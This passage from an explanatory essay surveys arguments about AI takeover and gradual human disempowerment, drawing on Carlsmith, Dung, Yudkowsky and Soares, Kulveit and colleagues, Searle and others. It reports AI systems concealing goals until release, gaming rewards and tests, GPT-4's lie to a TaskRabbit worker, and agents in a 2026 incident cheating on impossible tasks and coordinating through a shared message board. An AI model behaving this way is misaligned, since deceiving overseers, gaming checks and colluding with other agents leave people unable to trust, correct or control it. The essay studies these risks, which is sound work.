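The disempowerment premise is that humans would not correct these failures. Carlsmith does not think this is inevitable. A laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, and larger failures could lead to recalls, laws and treaties. Humanity has held back from some technologies, including human cloning. But developers might correct only the symptoms of a problem. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies that they will not detect. Clear warnings may not be enough either. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the climate problem was still growing when Carlsmith wrote in 2021.

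This premise can be true even if no single AI takes control. No one human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that one must show both that AI systems could seize vast power and that this would leave humans without power.

Carlsmith says least about the catastrophe premise. Someone might reject it because they expect the AI systems to create a good future, for example if all very intelligent minds come to share the same worthwhile goals. He doubts that they would. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, and that some of them may have a just claim to it, but he thinks people should choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

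### How training could produce unwanted goals

The alignment premise depends heavily on how a system would end up with the wrong goal when its developers are trying to give it the right one. Researchers have described two ways this can happen.

In reward misspecification, developers cannot measure what they want, so they reward a proxy that usually goes along with it. Training may then produce a system that scores well on the proxy without achieving the real aim. Thorstad gives an example from Leike and colleagues (2017), who rewarded a simulated agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering them. For more capable systems, the proxy is often human approval. People can only judge what they understand, so a system might win approval by hiding part of what it has done.

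In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere. This can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simple game to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. While keys were scarce, this made little difference, because opening chests required collecting keys anyway. In a game with plenty of keys, the agent collected them and ignored the chests.

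Carlsmith compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who care about sex, status and avoiding injury, and who use contraception. These goals are easier to learn than the goal of spreading one's genes, partly because they are simpler to represent and partly because the feedback comes sooner.

The tomato and key experiments show that both failures occur, but they are early results from very simple systems. They do not establish how often the failures would occur in a system trained on a large share of all human writing, or that the resulting goals would be dangerous. Thorstad argues that broader training should make misgeneralisation rarer, as it does in humans, and that no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment that the takeover argument requires.

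### Why a misaligned system might hide its goals

Bostrom's treacherous turn could happen with trained systems too. A system with a long-term goal that its developers would reject has a reason to behave well until they release it, since they would retrain or scrap it if it misbehaved. Carlsmith points out that a great many goals would give a system this reason, but few involve caring about what the developers want for its own sake. Selecting for good behaviour might therefore mostly select systems that behave well as a means to some other goal.

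That conclusion is not certain. The systems that score best might actually care about what their developers want. Researchers may also learn to read goals from a network's internal states, or find situations that reveal those goals. A system that cares only about the next few minutes also gains little from a long deception.

A selection process can produce something similar without any cleverness on the system's part, as Carlsmith illustrates with an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria. Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they reproduced. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria varied the test conditions so that the organisms could not easily recognise them, they evolved to use their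 faster methods only some of the time, at random, so some still passed the test. The organisms did not know they were being tested, and a system that did know could presumably do better.

### Dung, and Ngo and Bales

The philosopher Leonard Dung published a related argument in 2024, which concludes that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. According to Dung, humanity will be able to build AI capable of disempowering it, and will build it. Some of that AI will be misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and it will succeed. The last step is true almost by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. This makes the argument tidier than Carlsmith's, but leaves open whether people could stop a takeover, which becomes part of the first premise. Accepting that premise requires believing that humanity could build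 an AI able to overcome all the opposition it would meet, including from other AI systems.

Dung gives more weight than Carlsmith to the number of possible builders. New algorithms are hard to keep secret and computing power gets cheaper, so once one laboratory can build such a system, many others will soon be able to. Each would have to align its system at the first attempt, since nobody can correct a system that has already taken over. An early, well-aligned AI might stop the others, but Dung thinks this relies on several hopeful assumptions, such as that lessons from weaker systems carry over to much stronger ones and that the first builder is responsible. He thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, because an AI that did not need human labour would have little reason to keep people alive. In his recent work, Bostrom is much less sure of that.

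In an essay quoted by Thorstad, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Adam Bales call a system's goals misaligned "if they are undesirable from a human perspective". Carlsmith and Dung instead define misalignment relative to the designers' intentions, so they would count an AI as aligned if it faithfully served the would-be dictator who designed it. Ngo and Bales also base their case more closely on machine learning, citing goal misgeneralisation, the difficulty of interpreting complex networks, and a misaligned system's incentive to deceive. All three problems could arise even if a developer chose a perfect reward.

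### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the most extreme conclusion. In their 2025 book, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They say that nobody now knows how to make a safe superintelligence, not that making one is impossible. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, makes the same case in four steps and adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

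The first step is that AI will not stop at the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A much larger human brain would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made walking harder, but engineers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more processors.

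Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals. In their usage, an AI wants something if it persistently steers towards it, as a chess program steers towards winning. This does not require the AI to have feelings.

The third step is that the goals would very probably be wrong. Modern AI systems are, in the book's phrase, "grown, not crafted", and the goals they develop may differ from what their trainers selected for. Natural selection favored ancestors of ours who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could have predicted this from the selection pressure alone, and that a trained superintelligence would want things at least as strange. Keeping people alive and happy would be the best way to get very few of the things it might want.

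Finally, a superintelligence with such goals would be lethal, because it would use the world's resources for its own purposes and humans could not stop it. Here the book differs most from Carlsmith's report, which discusses many degrees of misalignment, including some that people could live with or correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a superintelligence whose goals were almost right would kill everyone.

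The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini are more hopeful about language models. According to Thorstad, they stress that these models understand ordinary morality well and so are much less prone to exploit a badly specified request. Thorstad tested this on GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the idea that an AI would take every instruction literally, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, since a system with hidden goals would have given the same answer. Carlsmith, like Bostrom, thinks an AI could understand what people want without pursuing it.

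Still, developers train models to describe good behaviour and also reward them for behaving well, and these rewards might produce goals fairly close to the intended ones. The disagreement is then about whether "fairly close" is good enough. Carlsmith's report, which predates the book, gives two reasons to be less confident that disaster will follow: training may discourage systems from considering plans to seize power, and humans, with the help of other AI systems, may stop systems that try.

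In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes a conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025. Gowers's main objection then was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now says that most of his arguments were of a kind that people who have studied the subject have already answered. He found the book better than he had expected, but is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

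### What replaces Bostrom's assumptions

All of these authors keep some form of instrumental convergence, and none of their arguments depends on a programmer writing down a bad goal. They differ in how much else they take from Bostrom.

| Version | What it drops or no longer needs | What it relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Superintelligence, a fast takeoff, one dominant AI, and agents that maximise a single measure of value | Planners that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and many organisations with reasons to deploy them |
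| Dung | Superintelligence and an intelligence explosion | The spread of cheap computing and know-how to many builders, each of whom must succeed at the first attempt |
| Ngo and Bales | A badly written goal as the source of misalignment | Goals that emerge from training, which are hard to detect and which a system may conceal |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A badly written goal as the source of misalignment | Goals that nobody can predict from the training; they keep superintelligence and its overwhelming advantage |

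Carlsmith's changes make the advantage premise easier to accept, because no project has to get far ahead of all the others. But he then has to explain why many separate failures would together cause humans to lose power. He answers that developers may all lack an alignment method that works at high levels of ability and lets them stay competitive. If so, most of the strongest systems could be misaligned at once while doing most of the world's scientific and economic work.

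He also no longer relies on the kind of agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips for ever. Dung is more willing to rely on it, since he thinks present training methods may produce systems that strictly optimise for a fixed set of goals. On Carlsmith's account, how much power an agent seeks depends on how hard that power is to get. Most people will not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI system that leaves human institutions alone today might therefore do so only because taking control of them is still difficult.

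## Gradual loss of control, and when losing power is a catastrophe

The arguments of Bostrom, Carlsmith and Dung all involve AI systems that try to gain power. Some writers think humanity could lose its future even if no AI system tries to gain power. Harm from AI in many separate areas might add up until civilisation collapses. Or civilisation might keep running smoothly while people lose their influence over it, because businesses, governments and cultures no longer need them.

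### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that AI causes many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken the systems society depends on until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. She compares this with climate change, where each emission is tiny but the total may do irreversible damage.

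The two hypotheses also differ in how the harm spreads. In one, a superintelligence could reach every important system, and nothing would restrain it. In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and the disruptions make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People struggle to tell real documents from fakes, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already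 unstable, collapse in the blackouts, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them so divided that attempts to restore order fail. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 turned from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a global crisis would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. The scenario still needs an explanation of why the survivors could not rebuild.

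If both hypotheses are plausible, governments need a different response to each kind of risk. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to that of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

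### How people could become unnecessary

Civilisation breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which it might seem to be thriving. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. They think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has needed human work and thought.

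People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and customers can pay mainly because they do useful work too. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income had gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI might do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear.

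Companies would have strong reasons to let AI replace people. A firm that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals. Human experts also take years to train, while AI systems are cheap to copy. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which speeds up the change. Rising wages would not show that workers are safe. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

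Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. In the past, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a ruler who treats the population too badly risks a revolt. Automated police and armies would weaken both restraints.

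Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a competition among ideas and customs that spread from person to person. Some harmful ideas have spread widely, but a movement that destroyed its followers usually died with them. An idea that AI systems could create and pass on to one another would not face this limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models can easily reproduce it.

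Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may lose even the basics.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer from investments or state payments, but control a shrinking share of economic activity | People cannot afford necessities, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials |
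| State | Elections continue and services are efficient, but AI systems draft and carry out most policy | People cannot understand the laws they live under, and officials or machines shut them out of decisions |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins, as many Indigenous cultures do in North America today | AI systems make culture mainly for one another, and use it to manipulate people |

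The state could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would protect people's incomes, but only by making them depend on a state that no longer needs them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the same group, describes how such conversations go. People worried about jobs say that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop caring about its citizens, they appeal to democratic culture, and when told that culture may drift too, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the economy, the state and culture would all be losing their need for people at the same time.

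People could gradually lose control without any AI system disobeying them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, restricting what AI systems may own or decide, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect restrictions mainly to delay the loss of control, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

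*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, questions whether this is a separate risk. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, the owners can have them manage investments, watch for threats and explain what is going on, so at least a few humans should stay in charge. The response concludes that any convincing version of the argument depends on misaligned AI or describes a small group of people taking power from everyone else. It does take seriously a middle case, in which the systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power.

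The essay on shell games offers a partial answer. Companies and governments will build the most capable AI systems, so those systems will probably serve institutions, and no individual may be able to change an institution's course. Someone can keep a title but lose the power that went with it. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which is a reason to doubt that people would give up power quietly.

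### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that their accounts explain what displaces people but neglect the social mechanisms that could slow, stop or redirect the process. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks future protests could be stronger, since many of the workers whom AI displaces will be highly skilled and good at organising.

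Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could similarly lead to strikes, laws or violence long before AI can replace most workers. He calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to change how AI develops. He also expects outcomes to differ from place to place, and therefore many branching futures instead of one long decline. The European Union, for example, has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has more control over its companies.

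Kulveit and colleagues can answer part of this. They ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and reply that any company or country that holds back will lose out to its competitors. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries with the strongest economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. Jedlička also says that both accounts consider only feedback that makes things worse. This is not quite fair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and asks how to tell when corrective forces can no longer contain a crisis.

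The machine-breakers are an awkward example for Jedlička, who concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could add that resistance works best when the powerful need the people who are resisting. A strike does little damage to an employer whose AI systems can do the strikers' work. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people resist while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers. People have a lot of leverage during that time, and Jedlička gives good reasons to think that some of them will use it, but they may wait too long if each step seems too small to be worth a fight.

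Two other papers describe how people might gradually lose control. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions will come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to AI, and people will then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first face competition from teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still doing some of it. Both papers describe pressures toward losing control, but neither shows that resistance would fail.

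Competition could plausibly lead organisations to hand over a great deal of work to AI, but that doesn't establish how far they would get before laws, strikes or treaties stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the process could end in catastrophe, and they think people can still intervene. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment. He has not refuted their argument, but he has shown that it supports the claim that catastrophe is possible better than it supports a prediction that it will happen.

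### Three ways to lose power

Even if people did lose power, this might not be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and never again having a realistic way to regain it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered in this sense. The paper adds that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a value judgement.

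Bales separates three things that "disempowerment" can mean. He has AI takeover in mind, but the distinctions are useful for gradual scenarios too.

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can make people do things they otherwise would not do. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it, so the coach does not dominate them.
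- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form relationships.
- Disenfranchisement: humans no longer have influence over how civilisation develops.

Bales rejects the simple argument that if AI systems gain power, humans must lose it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, but the cure also lets patients do more. AI systems' gains in power would harm people if the systems took resources that people need, or controlled people directly to use their labour or stop them from interfering.

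Bales thinks AI systems' abilities might have to fall within what he calls a "Goldilocks zone" for the systems to control people directly. Weak systems would be unable to do so, and very strong ones might have no reason to, because they might not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Even inside the zone, trading with people might take less effort and be safer than forcing them. A very strong system could still incapacitate people without giving them orders, by taking the resources they live on.

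The risk also depends on how broad the systems' goals are. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share purchase within the next minute has little reason to take over civilisation, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might have such a reason. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI, and that the arguments for those assumptions are still speculative.

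He mostly leaves aside how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, but his distinctions help with that question. If nearly everyone permanently lost the ability to live a decent life, humanity would have lost its potential on any ordinary understanding. It is less clear whether domination would have the same result. AI systems might be able to control people but never do it, or do it for ten years and then stop. Some philosophers think that living at a master's mercy is a serious wrong even if the master is kind, but a serious wrong need not destroy humanity's future.

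Disenfranchisement is the hardest case. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might flourish on Earth but have almost no say in what happens elsewhere. Anyone who measures humanity's potential by what it could achieve across the galaxy will think nearly all of it has been lost, while someone who cares mainly about whether people live well may see little to regret. Kulveit and colleagues are closer to the first view, because they count losing control over economic resources as an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fall.

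It also matters who held power before. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control to AI systems is different from a democracy losing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) obscures such differences by treating all three of his categories, and gradual disempowerment, as similar to what it calls loss of control.

### Would a future without humans be bad?

Carlsmith's final premise is that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad mentions three reasons someone might reject this premise, even if disempowerment meant that humanity disappeared.

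On one view, the world is no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality asks us to make people happy, not to create happy people. If humanity dies out, then, the people who might have been born later lose nothing, because they never exist. This would remove most of the loss that Bostrom calculates from the impersonal standpoint. But a violent takeover would also kill more than eight billion living people, and Narveson's view gives no reason to think that acceptable. His view matters more for a scenario in which people gradually stop having children and the last generation lives comfortably.

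The view also has a well-known difficulty. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony. If the child's misery counts against creating it, defenders of the view have to explain why a happy child's happiness does not count in favour. Someone who accepts the view can still care whether humanity goes extinct. Johann Frick, whom Thorstad cites alongside Narveson, doubts that we have reason to create people just because they would be happy, but he thinks that humanity is valuable in itself and that this gives us reason to preserve it.

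A more pessimistic reason is that future people might suffer. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Most people reject this conclusion and say they are glad to be alive, but Benatar thinks they overestimate how good their lives are. He also holds that a life not worth starting can still be worth continuing, so his argument does not justify killing anyone. If AI systems replaced us, they might also create huge numbers of conscious minds that suffer, in which case a pessimist would have no reason to prefer a future run by AI to ours.

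Thorstad's remaining reason is that our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. It is the only one of his three reasons that allows for a takeover leading to something positively good. If the machines were conscious, lived well and treated one another justly, their future would surely be better than an empty universe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is compatible with this view. Kasirzadeh's definition refers only to humanity, but she calls that a practical choice and does not deny that other sentient beings matter.

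Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious or have good lives. Bostrom describes a future in which economic growth continues after competition has eliminated consciousness, and calls it a "Disneyland with no children". A system whose goals came from a mistake in training might build something impressive that contained nothing of value. And if AI successors were wise and just, it is hard to see why they would need to kill us or take away our say in our own lives. Bales allows that once many AI systems with moral status existed, it might be fair for them to have more influence than humans, but he adds that this would not make it a good idea to create them.

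## The view that machines lack the intelligence or wants the argument needs

Whether machines could be conscious also matters to an earlier step of the takeover argument. Some philosophers think a computer has no mind and so cannot want anything, including power. Others doubt that anyone will ever build a machine intelligent enough to take over. Both views are part of a debate about whether machines can think, which began long before Bostrom wrote.

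### The Turing test and the Chinese room

In 1950 Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He was too optimistic about the date. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 what sort of person to play, and interrogators took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

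The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that passing such a test would not show understanding. He imagined himself in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People push messages in Chinese under the door. Searle looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the instructions prescribe and pushes them back. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it too handles symbols by their shape alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding.

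Many philosophers reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man in Searle's Chinese room does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and still know no Chinese. If his argument is sound, it also applies to today's language models. They do not follow a readable list of instructions, and the writer Robert Wright says in Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that they perform the core functions of a human mind, but a person could in principle do a model's arithmetic on paper.

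### Searle's review of Bostrom

Searle used this reasoning against Bostrom in his October 2014 review of *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books*. He wrote that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us are not a real danger, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Hibbard (2014) quotes this passage in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*.

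Searle distinguishes things that exist whatever anybody thinks, such as mountains, from things that exist only because people treat them in a certain way, such as money. He puts machine computation in the second group. In a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), he says that a person adding two and two really does addition, while a pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical states that people interpret as addition. By the same reasoning, a superintelligent computer would have no desires of its own, only electrical states that people could describe as desires.

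Searle accepts that consciousness is irrelevant for many purposes, since a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess without it. But he thinks the fear of a maliciously motivated superintelligence makes sense only if the malice is real, and that nothing unconscious can be malicious. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he also accepts that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight, though the motive would then be the programmer's.

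Searle leaves open the possibility that a machine could have a mind. An artificial heart need not contain muscle, but it has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart does not do. Similarly, an artificial brain would have to reproduce whatever in a real brain causes consciousness. He says nobody yet knows how much of the brain's chemistry this would require.

### Why the argument can do without a mind

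Bostrom's paperclip machine feels no malice, so it would be no safer if computers were incapable of malice. Hibbard replies to Searle that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. A computer that ran the world economy could do great harm whether or not it was conscious. Searle's own distinction supports this reply. He agrees that a machine's electrical states are real whatever anyone thinks of them. Those states can open a valve, empty a bank account or kill somebody, and these effects don't depend on anyone's interpretation either.

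The philosopher David Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave (quoted in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite 2022). He says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are "truly conscious or intelligent". Yudkowsky and Soares define goals in the same way, saying that an AI wants whatever it persistently steers towards. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection from Searle's, that the argument may use "intelligence" in two senses.

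Chess programs have goals in this sense. If you play against Stockfish, one of the strongest, you can't predict its next move, but you can be almost certain that you will lose. If you block one attack, it will find another. Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, points out that being able to win however the opponent moves is the same as being able to steer the board reliably to checkmate. Knowing whether Stockfish feels anything would not help you play against it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether it "wants" to win as a question of how the reader defines the word.

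If Searle is right about consciousness, a takeover would be worse, because the machines that replaced us could not have good lives.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why people naturally say that a chess program wants to win. They could try to predict its next move from the physical stance, by tracing the currents through its circuits, or from the design stance, by reading its code and assuming the code works as intended. Both would take far too long during a game. It is much quicker to adopt the intentional stance, which means treating the program as a rational player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and asking what such a player would do. For example, an opponent who leaves their queen undefended can predict that the program will probably take it.

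Dennett thought that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. Searle disagreed, saying that such systems only behave as if they had them. The takeover argument works on either view, since someone who agrees with Searle can still use the intentional stance to predict what a machine will do.

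The stance can mislead people who take it too far. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict what an AI system will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. The strong form can make a system seem safer than it is. For example, someone might assume that an AI agent would never go to extraordinary lengths to cheat on a pointless test, because no sensible person would.

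### Imitating a goal and pursuing one

The chess program Stockfish tries to win from every position, but language models may not pursue goals so consistently. They first learn to predict human writing, much of it by or about people with goals, so they can produce the words of an ambitious person without any ambition guiding what they do next. If a user asks for a villain's speech and then for a soup recipe, the recipe usually shows no sign of the villain's goals.

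GPT-4 needed researchers' help to carry out a deception that has become a popular story about AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that the model, unable to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out robots, hired a human through the website TaskRabbit to solve it and lied to him about having poor eyesight. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this account with the transcripts, which show that the researchers told the model to hire someone through TaskRabbit, gave it an account, a false name and a credit card, and used the website on its behalf. They also had to remind it what it was doing when it lost track halfway through. GPT-4 did invent the poor eyesight, but a model that needs this much help to hire one person is not going to overthrow a government.

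An AI system that is only imitating a rebel could still do real damage if it had access to real computers, just as an actor playing a poisoner could kill someone if the bottle on stage contained real poison. But a takeover would require a long effort against people trying to stop it, and a system that drops its plan when the conversation changes is unlikely to sustain that effort.

Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, reports an argument that language models will stay like this. Game-playing programs learn by reinforcement, trying things and getting a score, which gives them something like wants. According to the argument, this method works only in small worlds such as Go and simple video games, because the real world is too big and varied. Developers have since combined the two methods by taking a language model that has already learned a great deal from text and training it further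 by reinforcement on tasks such as writing software. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent an early method of this kind, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026) that present training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them.

Soares had given a reason to expect this when he argued that AI systems' failures at long tasks and their lack of want-like behaviour were "two sides of the same coin". A system that can finish a month's work has to keep aiming at the result when its first approach fails, and that is most of what wanting something means in the behavioural sense. If he is right, companies cannot build reliable agents for long projects without also making them behave more as if they want things, as Stockfish does.

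An episode in July 2026, known as the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models, suggests that this has started to happen. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to Cheung's summary of an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One discovered that it could leave messages for the others and asked for help, and about 1,200 agents ended up on the resulting message board. Unlike GPT-4, the agents did not need reminders of what they were doing.

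*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal critique of predictions of AI catastrophe, says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. The critique may be right about volition if the word means conscious choice, but the owner of a hacked computer would have the same problem either way. A better reason to doubt that the incident resembled a takeover is that the agents were trying to do well on a test. According to the account that accompanies Christiano's lectures, the main things missing were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely.

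### Gowers on whether AI has wants

Gowers once objected to Yudkowsky that AI has no wants, but he has since abandoned that objection. By October 2026 he put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". Cheung quotes him as explaining that he means only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", not felt urges. He thinks the Hugging Face incident and others like it have settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt.

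Gowers now calls his old objection a "layer-1 argument", one that occurs to people when they first think about a subject. He asks people who dismiss the risk for such reasons to learn the standard replies and answer them, though he does not say that those replies are conclusive.

His near-certainty is reasonable given his definition, but the definition is so easy to satisfy that the chess engine Stockfish, which nobody fears, satisfies it. In Cheung's summary, Gowers multiplies three probabilities: that AI has wants, that it wants to kill us if it has wants, and that it can kill us if it wants to. If the first is close to 1, nearly all the disagreement is about the other two. Cheung also infers that a model trained with a reward wants the reward. The agent that came to value keys as well as chests shows that this does not necessarily follow.

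Some critics think the behavioural reply concedes too much to people who fear AI. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) grants that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of retreating from the earlier prediction that AI systems would develop malign intentions to the claim that it is irrelevant whether they have intentions. The essay argues that it is relevant, because whether an AI really wants things affects what it will do.

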